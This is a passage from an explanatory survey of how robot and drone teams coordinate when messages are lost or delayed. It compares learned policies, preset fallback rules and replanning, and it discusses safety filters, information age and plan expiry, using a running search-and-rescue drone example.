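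Agarwal and colleagues trained QNet in a very simple simulation, where packets wait in one queue and the packet at the front has a fixed probability q of getting through in each time step. They varied q from 0.05 to 1 to imitate networks ranging from jammed to almost empty. A single policy trained over the whole range sent queries at nearly the same rate at every level of congestion. They got better results by training three policies on narrower ranges and, at each decision, taking the action with the highest score from any of the three.

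QNet was then tested, without further training, on 5 to 50 real Wi-Fi radios. With 5 radios, constant querying gave a smaller average tracking error than QNet, 0.6 metres against 1.0. With 40 radios, the error was 3.7 metres for constant querying and 2.0 for QNet. With 50, both did badly, at 31.3 metres for constant querying and 25.0 for QNet. QNet also did better than constant querying on recordings of slow cellular connections. The vehicles existed only in a traffic simulator, so the work involved no physical robots.

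Robots can also learn how long to wait for their teammates' messages before acting, as agents do in DACOM, a method by Yuan and colleagues. On the two-drone track, a short wait might let B's bid arrive, but a long one would waste flying time if the link was dead.

*MUTE* (2026) studies teams that learn which messages they can do without. In one of its ten benchmarks, a team using the new method still won about 90% of its games with nearly 80% of messages missing. In several benchmarks, the win rates of earlier methods collapsed once the loss passed 20% to 30%. The new method keeps the messages that matter most for performance, so that win rate shows how little of the traffic the team needed. The team might do much worse if somebody else chose which 80% to remove.

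*CHORUS* (2026) removes all messages between robots. Its robots lift baskets and hand over books by watching each other through cameras. Each robot may still need a network to reach the computer that runs its policy. Large differences in delay can put the robots out of step and into situations unlike their training data.

### Falling back on a short plan

A policy can also plan several actions ahead and carry out only the first before planning again. If messages stop, the robot still has the rest of the plan. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026) uses this approach for robots that must cross a shared space without colliding. Its policy learned by imitating an expert program that could see all the robots, not by reinforcement learning.

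Each robot senses only its nearest neighbour and exchanges short lists of numbers with the others. Nobody specifies what the numbers mean, and the robots learn during training what is useful to send. At every step, each robot takes its previous plan, adds random noise to it and refines it using its latest observation and messages. Without messages, it can continue with the old plan or refine it from its own observation alone.

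Koirala and Campbell trained a policy without any communication dropout. With perfect communication, 97% of robots in teams of four reached their goals without a collision, compared with 31% for a version of the policy without communication. They then switched communication off for 50%, 75% or 95% of the steps in a run. Across 50 random layouts for each condition, success fell gradually as dropout increased. In the example runs they show, all four robots still reached their goals at 75% dropout, but only one did at 95%.

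The difficulty of 75% dropout, like that of any average loss rate, depends on how the silent steps cluster. If they are scattered at random, a plan has to last only a few steps at a time, but one unbroken silence covering three quarters of the journey would be much harder. The researchers also ran the policy on four small wheeled robots, which swapped places diagonally, but they report no message loss in that trial.

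### When success rises as messages disappear

In *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026), learned policies surprisingly succeeded more often with added message dropout than without it. In this simulation, at least 30% of a group of 25 drones had to reach a target at the same time, against simulated opponents. Training raised message dropout in steps from zero to 60%. The resulting policies succeeded in 35% of test runs with no added dropout and in 62% with 75% dropout. A repeat with different random seeds gave 71% and 89%. The difference between the two sets of seeds was at least as large as the rise within either set, but the rise appeared in both.

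Jiang suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that dropout in training discouraged strategies that depend on close coordination. Each drone may have learned to head for the target more decisively on its own, which would be a better strategy with or without messages.

Another possible explanation is that working links had become unfamiliar to the policy, as they apparently were to the tag team trained without messages. Dropout reached 60% after 200 of the 600 training updates and presumably stayed there. The policy also receives the current dropout rate as an input. A test with no added dropout therefore resembled only the earliest part of training, while tests at 50% and 75% were close to what the policy had practised most. Unfamiliarity can't be the full explanation if the slight rise from 27% to 35% among policies trained without dropout is real, but that rise is small compared with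 the variation between seeds.

Either way, success at 75% dropout is weak evidence that a team can coordinate without messages, because the benchmark task appears to require little communication. A hand-written rule that steers each drone towards the target and away from threats and neighbours succeeded in every run, at every level of dropout. Jiang had also made several changes after every learned policy failed every time, including lowering the share of drones that must arrive together from 50% to 30%.

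### Random loss and deliberate jamming

Most of this evidence comes from small simulations in which chance decides which messages are lost.

| Study | Where the policy ran | How messages failed |
|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | Simulation, mostly two to four robots | At random |
| Kafadar and colleagues | Simulation, two to four robots | At random |
| Communication-constrained priors | Simulation | In random bursts, or according to distance |
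| Sun and colleagues | Simulated warehouse | Between groups only |
| Koirala and Campbell | Simulation, then four real robots | Off for 50% to 95% of steps, in simulation only |
| Jiang | Simulation, 25 drones | At random, plus fixed jammed areas |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Real Wi-Fi radios and cellular recordings, simulated vehicles | Through congestion and weak signals |
| Liu and colleagues | Real robots | Delays, losses and missing parts, simulated in training |

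Even the tests with bursty losses were mild. The tag game and its companion tasks lasted only 25 steps, which the paper suggests may have been too short for the bursts to have their full effect. Kafadar and colleagues leave clustered losses to future work. Most of these policies have never been trained or tested on a long outage, such as a drone losing contact for two minutes behind a ridge.

An opponent can do more damage than random loss while blocking fewer messages. Suppose a team sends 100 messages, and five of them determine which robot goes where. Random loss of 20% removes one of those five on average, and removes all five about once in 3,000 missions. A jammer that transmits at the right moment can remove all five, and the measured loss would be only 5%. Encryption may hide the messages' contents, but not necessarily the burst of traffic when a team renegotiates its plan.

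Researchers train policies against active jammers, but mostly to protect the communication link. In *Covertness Recovery in Multi-RAT UAV Swarms Under Post-Detection Threat Escalation*, Wu, Xia and colleagues (2026) use learning to re-establish hidden communication between drones after an adversary has detected them. Unlike most learned policies, theirs keeps adapting during use. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) deals with jammers whose next move depends only on their current one. Neither paper addresses how the drones should divide a search or avoid each other if the link stays down.

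None of the studies in the table include a jammer that learns which interruptions do the most harm. A frozen policy could be especially vulnerable to such a jammer, because once the jammer finds a pattern that sends two drones to the same hut, that pattern is likely to work again.

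## Are preset or learned behaviours more dependable, and can they be combined?

A jammer can exploit a preset rule by triggering it, but the drone's owner knows exactly what the drone will do. A learned policy that is frozen after training is harder to exploit because an opponent has to experiment to find out what confuses it. Which approach is more dependable depends on whether the owner needs behaviour that is predictable or behaviour that is hard to exploit.

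| | Preset behaviour | Replanning | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected conditions | Reliable but often wasteful | Good while the team's information is current | Often fastest, at least in small teams |
| Unforeseen conditions | Same action, whether or not it fits | Adjusts to whatever its model includes | May fail without warning |
| Predictability | High, if others know the rule has started | High for teammates with the same information | Low for people, though teammates can learn to predict it |
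| Ease of testing | Easy for one robot, harder for a team | Hard | Hardest |
| Informed adversary | Can trigger the rule | Can block or forge the inputs | Can search for inputs that cause mistakes |

### Learned and hand-written methods on the same bad links

Few studies test learned and hand-written coordination under the same communication failures. Lott and Honary's benchmark included no learned policy, and Sun and colleagues compared their warehouse system only with other learned systems.

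Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty*, using simulated teams of unmanned boats. Some jobs needed one boat and others needed several at once. Storms drifted across the map, and boats inside them moved and worked more slowly and lost more messages. The researchers ran 100 missions in each of 18 settings, and the learned policy had the shortest average mission time in every setting. The table shows two settings in which half the jobs were information gathering.

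| Method | 12 boats, 50 tasks (time steps) | 100 boats, 400 tasks (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 75.9 | 87.3 |
| Greedy rule on each boat | 85.8 | 93.6 |
| CBBA auction | 90.5 | 105.3 |
| Greedy rule on a central computer | 101.8 | 91.4 |
| Hungarian method on a central computer | 109.0 | 99.5 |

The central methods did worst with 12 boats because a boat could act only if its report reached the central computer and an order came back. The auction needed several rounds of messages, which Lin and colleagues suggest is why it did worse than a simple greedy rule that needed hardly any messages.

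It is unclear how much of the learned policy's lead comes from coping with lost messages, because the storms also slowed the boats and the researchers did not vary the two effects separately. The policy had also trained on storms from the same generator as the test storms, while the other methods estimated travel times as if there were no storms. With 100 boats, the policy's lead over the central greedy rule was about 5%, which could be chance, since mission times typically varied by about 25 steps between runs.

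Persson, Lidman and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms*, found that learning lost its advantage as the team grew. Their simulated drones had to relay one package of data to a base, in some scenarios past a moving jammer that shortened their radio range. The hand-built method planned the whole relay from the starting positions and followed the plan without corrections. Across 10,000 starting positions, the better of two learning methods scored about the same as the hand-built method with up to five drones and usually delivered sooner with up to seven, but it scored clearly worse with nine. Every drone knew the positions of all the other drones and the jammer, so this comparison does not test lost or outdated messages. In Jiang's drone task, where messages did go missing, a hand-written rule beat every learned policy.

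How much a team depends on messages can matter more than whether its behaviour is learned. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested robots with simple fixed rules that needed a coordinator to keep broadcasting their next waypoint. The robots reached 96.7% of their waypoints with perfect links and 10.0% when 80% of messages were lost. Sending every message twice raised the lower figure to 21.9%. Each robot had only three waypoints, so loading the list before departure would have removed the problem. In another test, where robots combined their lists of detected objects, their accuracy score was 95.8 without any messages and 14.0 when they used badly outdated ones.

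*Resilient Decentralized Ergodic Coverage for Scalable Multi-Robot Systems in Unknown Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes a search method that needs few messages. In simulation, six robots took an average of 201 steps to cover an area with full communication and 228 with none.

### Outside the expected conditions

A learned policy can handle some changes that it was not trained for. Lin and colleagues trained theirs with at most 30 boats, and it still worked with 100. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained on imperfect links had a success rate only 5.5 percentage points lower under 30% loss and an extra 100 milliseconds of delay.

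Learned controllers are less safe when delays are longer than those in training. In *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, Ballotta and Talak (2024) trained a collision-avoidance controller on 10 simulated robots, with a predictor that used how old the received information was. The predictor made the team much safer when messages arrived late. Adding more robots to the same space gave each robot more neighbours, which lengthened the delays, and collisions became more common under the two longer delay settings.

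A preset rule has no training range, but it can still fail outside the conditions its designer had in mind. At Docklands, "hold position" was a sensible command until the wind became too strong for the drones to stay in place.

### Predicting a teammate

A robot could plan around a teammate's lost-link procedure, as an air traffic controller can, if it knew the procedure had started. But knowing the procedure isn't always enough, because the teammate may be unable to follow it.

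In *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100 drones flying through a gap 2.3 metres wide. The drones took turns on one radio channel, so each drone got a new measurement of a given neighbour only once per round, which lasted half a second with 100 drones. In one version, each drone assumed between measurements that its neighbours were following the shared route plan. But crowding slowed the drones to about half the planned speed, so they kept giving way to neighbours that hadn't yet reached their predicted positions. Between 59% and 93% of the drones never reached the goal.

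Fitting a straight line to each neighbour's last four measured positions worked much better, and a neural network did better still in the main tests. But when each measurement error lasted a whole round, as it would on a real receiver, the straight-line formula was about as safe as the network for rounds of up to 250 milliseconds.

### Why a team is hard to test

Five robots have 20 directed links, because each robot can transmit to four others and a message may get through in one direction but not the other. At each step, every link either works or fails, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible link patterns.

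The robots' states multiply this number. Five robots can occupy different cells of an 8-by-8 grid in 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60 ways, or about 915 million. Together with the link patterns, this gives about 960 trillion combinations for a single step. A computer checking a million combinations per second would need about 30 years to check them all. If the robots are interchangeable, many combinations are equivalent and the time falls to about three months, but the next step has another million link patterns. Over ten steps, the links can fail in 2²⁰⁰ ways, or about 10⁶⁰, and a policy with memory may respond differently to each.

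Model checking searches every state a system can reach, so it works only for very small teams. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which it was feasible only for fewer than four robots. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) reduces the number of states by recording positions relative to one robot. Earlier analyses had stopped at three robots on an 8-by-8 grid.

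A lost-link procedure is easier to test because it doesn't depend on the links between robots. Each drone's response depends mainly on its own timer, so a tester can check the drones one at a time, but must also check for collisions between drones whose timers run out at different moments. Replanning depends on the pattern of links, but people can read the algorithm and sometimes prove that a property holds in every case. Neural networks are much harder to verify this way.

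Testers can also run a random sample of missions. If n runs produce no collision, the chance of a collision per run is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Mikołajczyk and colleagues had 250 runs without a collision, which puts the limit at 1.2%. Showing that fewer than one run in 10,000 ends in a collision would take about 30,000 runs without one. These limits apply only to the kinds of link failure the testers sampled.

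Simulated failure rates do not carry over exactly to real robots. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) compared a simple simulation, a detailed one and real robots, and found that robots broke the safety requirements in all three, but at different rates. Partial faults also need testing, because they can cause more trouble than complete failures. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a swarm in which this happened.

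### An adversary who has studied the system

None of these studies tests all three kinds of behaviour against the same adversary, so any ranking rests on reasoning. An opponent who captures a drone can quickly learn its preset rule, but the designer can limit the damage by choosing a response that is harmless even when triggered deliberately. If the robots replan by bidding for tasks, an attacker who can forge messages might outbid them all for the bridge, and no robot would go there.

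A captured learned policy is harder to understand, but the opponent can run it in simulation millions of times to find what makes it fail. The attack may not have to reach every robot, since Bansal and Gangwani cite work in which attacking one agent's observations could collapse the whole team's performance.

The best argument for preset rules is that people can find out how they fail before the mission. A learned policy's average success rate is a poor guide to how it will perform under the specific pattern of link failures that an opponent chooses. However, a preset rule can pass its bench test and still produce the wrong behaviour during the mission.

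The best argument for learning is that nobody can write a sensible rule for every situation, while a policy can be trained in millions. But designers still have to decide which situations to simulate. Learning also had less of an advantage in the experiments than this argument suggests, since simple formulas and rules sometimes did as well or better.

### A simple controller behind a learned one

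The Simplex design lets a robot use a controller that nobody has proved safe. It adds a simpler controller, which engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module checks whether the robot could leave the recoverable states before the next check. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can still keep the robot safe from there.
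3. If it could, the simple controller takes over.
4. The learned controller gets control back once the safety margin is comfortably large again.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its simple controller carries out a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every robot its own copy of the design. If the safety margin between two robots can shrink by at most 2 metres before the next check, the simple controller takes over when the margin falls below 2 metres. It might hand control back only at 10 metres, because switching back at 2 would make the robot alternate rapidly between controllers. While the simple controller is in charge, each robot takes half the responsibility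 for keeping the pair apart, so the two don't have to negotiate.

Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the simple backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup controller can itself be a neural network. In the paper's study of groups of F-16 aircraft, the checks prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

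### Filters that change unsafe actions

A safety filter leaves the learned policy in charge but changes its action when necessary, and by as little as possible. The filter that Mikołajczyk and colleagues used is a control barrier function, which limits how fast two drones may approach each other. If d is their distance in metres, the filter computes

h = d² − 0.7²

greatest closing speed = 20h / 2d

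Two drones 1 metre apart may approach each other at up to 5.1 metres per second. At 0.8 metres the limit falls to 1.9 metres per second, and at 0.7 metres they may not move any closer. The drones collide at 0.3 metres, so this leaves a margin of 0.4 metres for errors.

A shield does the same job for a choice between separate actions, such as "go" and "wait". If two drones, A and B, reach a narrow gap together, a central shield can let either one go while the other waits. Splitting this shield between the drones is risky. "Go" is safe for either drone if the other waits, so a careless split lets both go. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this loss of coordination as a known problem. One solution that works without messages is a fixed right of way, in which B always waits, even when A isn't coming.

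### Behaviour trees with fixed fallbacks

A behaviour tree is a set of conditions and actions that software checks repeatedly in a fixed order. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, put a learned controller at the end of that order. If the robot is close to danger, an emergency routine runs. If it is safe but the learned controller has used up its time, a conventional controller takes over. Otherwise, the learned controller runs.

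This arrangement guarantees that the robot stays safe and eventually reaches its goal only if the emergency routine moves it far enough from danger before giving up control, and the conventional controller can then reach the goal without triggering that routine again. If the route ran along a cliff edge, the emergency routine could keep moving the robot away from the edge while the conventional controller moved it back. Sprague and Ögren illustrated the method by balancing a pole on a cart, a task with no teammates. A designer could add a branch that makes a drone hover when a nearby teammate has been silent for too long.

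### When safety depends on where the others are

Auto GCAS has the advantage that the ground doesn't move. If a moving teammate's messages stop, the decision module or filter may be using the same outdated position as the learned policy. In that case, the module or filter detects no problem, so the backup controller never takes over.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues measured this effect in simulated swarms, which had no collisions when positions were noisy but current. When positions were outdated, collisions began once a round of measurements took longer than 125 to 175 milliseconds, depending on the size of the swarm. At 250 milliseconds, 7% of drones collided in swarms of 25, 48% in swarms of 50 and 95% in swarms of 100. Pairs of drones often approached each other at 4 metres per second or more, fast enough to cover the 0.4-metre allowance in a tenth of a second.

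Raising the minimum distance from 0.7 to 0.9 metres increased the share of colliding drones in swarms of 50 from 48% to 72%. The drones crowded at the gap had no room for the extra spacing, so the filter had to relax its limits. Predicting the neighbours' current positions helped, but the network's predictions slowed swarms of 100 by about a quarter.

Sun and colleagues' warehouse filter has the same weakness, because their proof that robots from different groups can't collide requires exact positions. In tests with 20% loss, they saw no collisions among teams of 40 to 100 robots, and the filter changed fewer than 8% of the moves. They ran 100 tests for each team size, so the result is still consistent with collisions in up to 3% of runs. They don't report collision rates for 40% or 60% loss.

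*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) describes a field test in which researchers tried to make robots collide 140 times. The software detected every attempt, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and the robots avoided every collision. The paper also warns that limited hardware can undermine a method that is sound in theory.

Robots can keep a guarantee without messages by allowing for every place a silent teammate could have reached. But a teammate moving at 15 metres per second could be anywhere within 150 metres after 10 seconds, so the filter would soon have to stop the whole team. Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) calculates a minimum probability of staying safe from the delay and the rate of data loss. The result depends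 on an accurate estimate of the loss rate, and a jammer can change that rate. Cameras can replace the missing messages if the robots can see each other. The proof by Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues requires every robot to sense its neighbours accurately and run the same design.

The most robust combination gives each robot limits it can check by itself. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* searches for separate obligations for each robot that together keep the whole team safe, and the robots then learn while meeting these obligations. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that simulated robots with partial views reached most of their targets without collisions.

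In the valley, each of the six drones could have its own altitude band and use a learned policy to search within it. As long as a drone's altimeter works and it stays in its band, it can't hit a teammate, regardless of what the radio or the policy does. But a drone in the top band could not descend for a closer look at a red jacket.

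## How does a plan go out of date, and how can a robot tell?

Most of a robot's plan, such as which strip to search, where to meet and which vehicle to follow, depends on facts that may have changed since the last message. A rule that keeps each drone in its own altitude band is one of the few parts that stay valid however long the radio is silent.

### How old the information is

The survey *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the age of information, which is the time since the newest report received from a robot was generated. This age grows by one second every second until a newer report arrives, then drops to the age of that report.

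Suppose drone B reports its position every T seconds, and each report either reaches drone A at once or fails to arrive, with independent probability p. On a graph, A's age of information about B is a row of triangles. If Y seconds pass between two deliveries, the triangle is Y wide and Y high, so its area is Y²/2. The average age is the total area divided by the total time:

average age = (average of Y²) / (2 × average of Y)

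The number of reports B has to send until one arrives averages 1/(1 − p), and the square of that number averages (1 + p)/(1 − p)². Multiplying the first by T and the second by T² gives

average age = T(1 + p) / 2(1 − p) = T(1/(1 − p) − 1/2)

| Loss, with one report a second | Average gap between deliveries | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| 40%, independent | 1.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 40%, bursty (ρ = 0.8) | 1.7 s | 3.8 s |
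| 90%, independent | 10 s | 9.5 s |

At 90% loss, the average age is nearly as long as the average gap, rather than half of it, because long gaps take up most of the time. At 40% loss, bursty losses triple the average age for the same reason, even though just as many reports arrive. Any fixed delay on the link adds to the age.

A robot can track how old its information is if every report carries the time it was made and the robots' clocks agree. In Agarwal and colleagues' tracking system, a report older than the one already held doesn't reset this age. The drones in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Planning for Multirotors* (2023) broadcast the times they started and finished computing each plan. A receiver can then estimate the delay on the link, and the drones adjust their planning rate to suit the delay.

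### From seconds to metres

A robot can't tell how wrong a report is from its age alone. A minute-old report of a parked car may still be exact. But a vehicle that can move at up to 10 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere in a circle whose radius grows by 10 metres every second, so the circle's area grows with the square of the time.

| Time since the last report | Any direction | On one straight road | Within 15° of a known heading |
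|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.03 km² | 200 m of road | 0.003 km² |
| 60 s | 1.1 km² | 1,200 m of road | 0.09 km² |

A drone can search a far smaller area if it has the vehicle's road or heading, but that information has to be right. If the drone predicts that the vehicle has driven 600 metres north in the last minute, but it turned east just after the last report and drove 600 metres that way, the prediction is 849 metres out. Assuming that the vehicle hadn't moved would have been only 600 metres out. The vehicle is also outside the area the drone is searching, so the drone won't find it.

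Srivastava and Dames (2026), in *A Kinetic Theory of Encounter-Based Information Propagation in Multi-Robot Systems*, studied how age turns into error when robots share data only as they happen to pass each other. Simulated robots tracked one moving target, and whenever two met, both kept the fresher estimate. Two quantities summarise each set-up:

coverage = number of robots × π × (radio range)² / area

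staleness = target speed × average age / longest distance across the area

The error fell steeply as coverage rose from about 0.23 to 0.60. Below about 0.23, most robots never received information about the target. Six drones with a radio range of 300 metres in a valley of 4 square kilometres would have a coverage of 0.42, in the middle of this steep fall.

Across 256 combinations of team size, area, range and target speed, coverage alone accounted for 74% of the variation in error. Adding staleness raised this only to 76%, so in these simulations whether information arrived at all mattered much more than how fresh it was. In settings the formula had not been fitted to, it accounted for an average of only 44% of the variation.

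The error also has a limit. Two random points in a square 100 metres wide are about 52 metres apart on average, so once an estimate is no better than a random guess, further ageing does not make it worse. At that point, better radios help only if they make the information fresher. Faster robots, longer-range sensors or a better prediction of the target's movement may help more.

A report's age can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the report, so some researchers also measure how much usefulness it has lost. Zhao, Cui and Ni (2025) propose such a measure in *A Novel Indicator for Quantifying and Minimizing Information Utility Loss of Robot Teams*, so that robots with little bandwidth can send the most valuable updates first.

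### Four ways a plan stops fitting

| What changed | Example in the valley | What the drone's own sensors can show |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The walker moves into a strip already searched | Changes within view, but not those elsewhere |
| A teammate | Drone 5 crashes, or goes home early | Its absence from a place where it should be visible |
| The robot's own position estimate | Satellite navigation drifts by 80 metres | A disagreement between two independent sensors |
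| The operator's intention | The walker turns up at home, and the operator calls off the search | Nothing |

These causes can look alike. If drone 4 doesn't see drone 5 at the waterfall, drone 5 may be missing, or drone 4 may be at the wrong waterfall. Drone 4 should therefore check its own position against a landmark before it reports a lost teammate. Radio silence is even more ambiguous, because a silent drone may have crashed or may just be behind a ridge that blocks its signal.

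Unlike other changes that can make a plan out of date, a change in the operator's intention can reach a drone only through a message. A hillside looks the same whether or not anyone still wants it searched, however good the drone's camera or algorithms are. The operator therefore has to decide before take-off how long the order should stand if no message arrives.

### Checking what the plan assumes

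Execution monitoring means checking whether a plan is still working while a robot carries it out. The simplest monitors check the current action. The survey *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) describes systems that detect when an action is stuck, failing or taking too long, then stop it and replan.

That catches a problem only once it has begun to interfere. A monitor can catch it earlier by checking the conditions each step depends on, if the planner has recorded them. Drone 4's plan might depend on wind below 8 metres per second, enough battery for the trip home and drone 5 searching the next strip. *Programming Robot Behaviors with Execution Management Functions* (2021) attaches such checks to individual behaviours. For example, software that recognises objects first checks that there is enough light.

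*Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) uses plan analysis to determine what the robot should watch. For example, a fallen tree matters to a ground robot whose route it blocks, but not to a drone overhead. Knowing which facts each step depends on also lets the robot repair part of the plan instead of starting again. The same information can reveal opportunities, such as an open bridge that the planner had assumed was closed.

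Writing down an assumption is useless if nothing responds when it stops being true. At Docklands, the programmed sequence continued when the wind exceeded the drones' limit.

The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) notes that a robot may detect a failure correctly and still choose the wrong remedy, so some systems test a proposed correction before carrying it out. Retrying, for example, would be the wrong remedy for a drone that can't make headway against the wind.

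### When a plan should expire

The planner can set an expiry time for facts that the robot can't check. A reasonable limit for a position report is the error the robot can tolerate divided by the target's top speed. If a drone's camera covers 90 metres in every direction, a report of a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second should expire after 9 seconds, and a report of a walker moving at 1.5 metres per second after a minute.

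An expiry time runs from when somebody last confirmed the order or observed the fact, whereas the lost-link timer depends only on whether heartbeats arrive. The ground station keeps sending heartbeats even if the operator has walked away or forgotten that drone 4 is still working from this morning's map. An expiry time can end the plan in these cases, even though the link is working perfectly. It can also let a drone finish a ten-minute strip without any communication, if the operator decided beforehand that ten minutes was acceptable.

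When the time runs out, the drone has to fall back on a preset behaviour, with its weaknesses. A short expiry time will sometimes send a drone home two minutes before it would have found the walker. The right length depends on whether it is worse to abandon a good plan too early or follow an outdated one for too long, which the drone can't determine from its sensors.

### A teammate that isn't where it should be

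Robots that know each other's plans can check them by sight. In Reasoner and Bezzo (2026), *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations*, the robots had no radio at all and had to find a task that needed the whole team. Each robot predicted where the others would be. When it saw one, it computed

difference = distance between the predicted and the observed position

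If the difference exceeded a set threshold, the robot concluded that its prediction was wrong and that the other robot had probably learned something. It then turned its search away from the other robot. A robot that had found the task could therefore turn a teammate towards it by appearing on the side of the teammate farthest from the task.

In 600 simulated trials, this method did at least as well as simple prediction 93.3% of the time and worse in about 40 trials. When a robot chose to fetch a teammate, the mission took 169 seconds (about 21%) less on average, although that average seems to include only the trials that improved.

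Reasoner and Bezzo also count failing to see a teammate as evidence, but it is weaker evidence than an unexpected sighting. Say drone 4 starts out 95% sure that drone 5 is on schedule, and its camera spots a drone that is really there 80% of the time. After one failed look, the chance that drone 5 is on schedule is

0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05) = 79%

After a second failed look, farther along drone 5's route, the probability is 43%. This figure assumes that the two looks are independent. In fog, both would fail for the same reason, and drone 4 would overestimate the chance that drone 5 was no longer flying its route.

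*Robust Online Epistemic Replanning of Multi-Robot Missions* (Bramblett, Miloradović and colleagues, 2024) describes what a robot can do when a teammate isn't where it was expected. Each robot predicts three positions for every teammate, assuming it travels at 100%, 80% or 60% of its normal top speed. A teammate that isn't at the first position may be slow. If it isn't at any of the three, a robot goes back along the teammate's route until it finds it. Robots within radio range bid for the missing robot's jobs. They don't assume that robots out of range know about the change, so one of them may have to go and tell the others.

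To make such discoveries likely, the planner lets the robots' routes cross, even if that makes the mission up to 30% longer. In simulations with two to five robots, missions finished much sooner than with a method in which robots completed their own jobs before looking for missing teammates. The advantage was smaller in larger teams, where robots met less often. But at least one robot broke down or slowed down in every simulated mission, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the longer routes add when nothing goes wrong. In the physical tests, a motion-capture system gave the small drones their positions, which removed the risk of a drone looking in the wrong place.

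### Plans that tolerate late news

Some plans stay sound even if messages arrive late. In *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities* (2016), a robot enters a spot on a shared route only after it has counted enough messages to know that the robots due there earlier have left. A late message delays the robot but can't cause a collision. If a message never arrives, the robot waits indefinitely unless somebody resends it.

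*Robust MADER* (2023) lets drones keep moving. A drone announces its intended path, then keeps checking for conflicts for a set period. The guarantee against collisions holds if no message takes longer than that period to arrive. The method doesn't cover a complete loss of contact.

Planners can also check before the mission whether a schedule will still work if news arrives late. Suppose drone A needs between 10 and 20 minutes to survey a building, and ground robot B must enter within a certain time after A finishes.

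| B must enter | B hears that A has finished | Can the schedule always work? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 minutes after A finishes | Never | Yes, if B enters between minutes 20 and 25 |
| 0 to 5 minutes after | 1 to 4 minutes late | Yes, if B enters on hearing |
| 0 to 5 minutes after | 0 to 12 minutes late | No |
| 0 to 5 minutes after | Never | No |

*Variable-Delay Controllability* (Bhargava, Muise and Williams, 2018) gives an efficient algorithm that makes this check for whole networks of events. It also proves that a message is worthless in the worst case if its delay is at least as uncertain as the timing of the event it reports. In the third row, the delay varies by 12 minutes and the survey time by only 10. If the message reaches B at minute 22, A could have finished at any time from minute 10 to minute 20, which is the range B already knew.

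The same proof shows that if a message's delay has no upper limit, as can happen under jamming, the check has to treat the message as one that never comes, even if it usually arrives within a second. A schedule that must work under jamming therefore needs enough slack to work without the message, as in the first row.

### Changing plans too often or too seldom

A robot should drop a plan that no longer makes sense, but if it drops its plan at every surprise, it will never finish anything. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that the longer a machine deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its reasoning.

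Kinny and Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using Tileworld, a simulated grid where a program fills holes with tiles while objects appear and disappear. Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complex version of Tileworld for *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. The programs ranged from the most committed, which seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan, to the least committed, which stopped to weigh every change it noticed. Pollack compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination.

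The committed program scored higher, and the difference was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. Its advantage was small in a slow world, where there was time to reconsider everything. The advantage grew as the world changed faster, then shrank when changes came so quickly that a program that stuck to its plan missed too many opportunities.

The committed program was meant to save thinking time, which matters less now that computers are far faster. It also worked alone. For both reasons, its results don't show that robots should usually stick to their plans. In a team, the stronger reason for commitment is that teammates out of contact still base their own plans on the old one. Reasoner and Bezzo's robots therefore speed up after going around an obstacle, to get back to where their teammates would expect them.

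One compromise is to keep the parts of a plan that others rely on and change the rest. In *BodyGuards* (2026), a team of robots escorts people through unknown surroundings. Between meetings, the robots revise their exploration as they discover new things, but they plan around the next agreed meeting.

A drone can sometimes make the decision with simple arithmetic. If drone 4 takes over drone 5's strip now, the detour adds 200 seconds. If it doesn't, and drone 5 is lost, nobody will notice until the end and the mission will take 600 seconds longer. Drone 4 should turn back if the chance that drone 5 is lost is more than one in three. That chance is 21% after one failed look for drone 5 and 57% after two, so drone 4 should carry on after the first and turn back after the second. The weak point of this calculation is that somebody had to guess the initial 95% chance that drone 5 was still working.

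### When the groups meet again

After a partition, each group comes back with its own records and plan. For example, three of the drones may have been at the head of the valley and three at the foot.

| Item | Group at the head | Group at the foot | Sensible merge |
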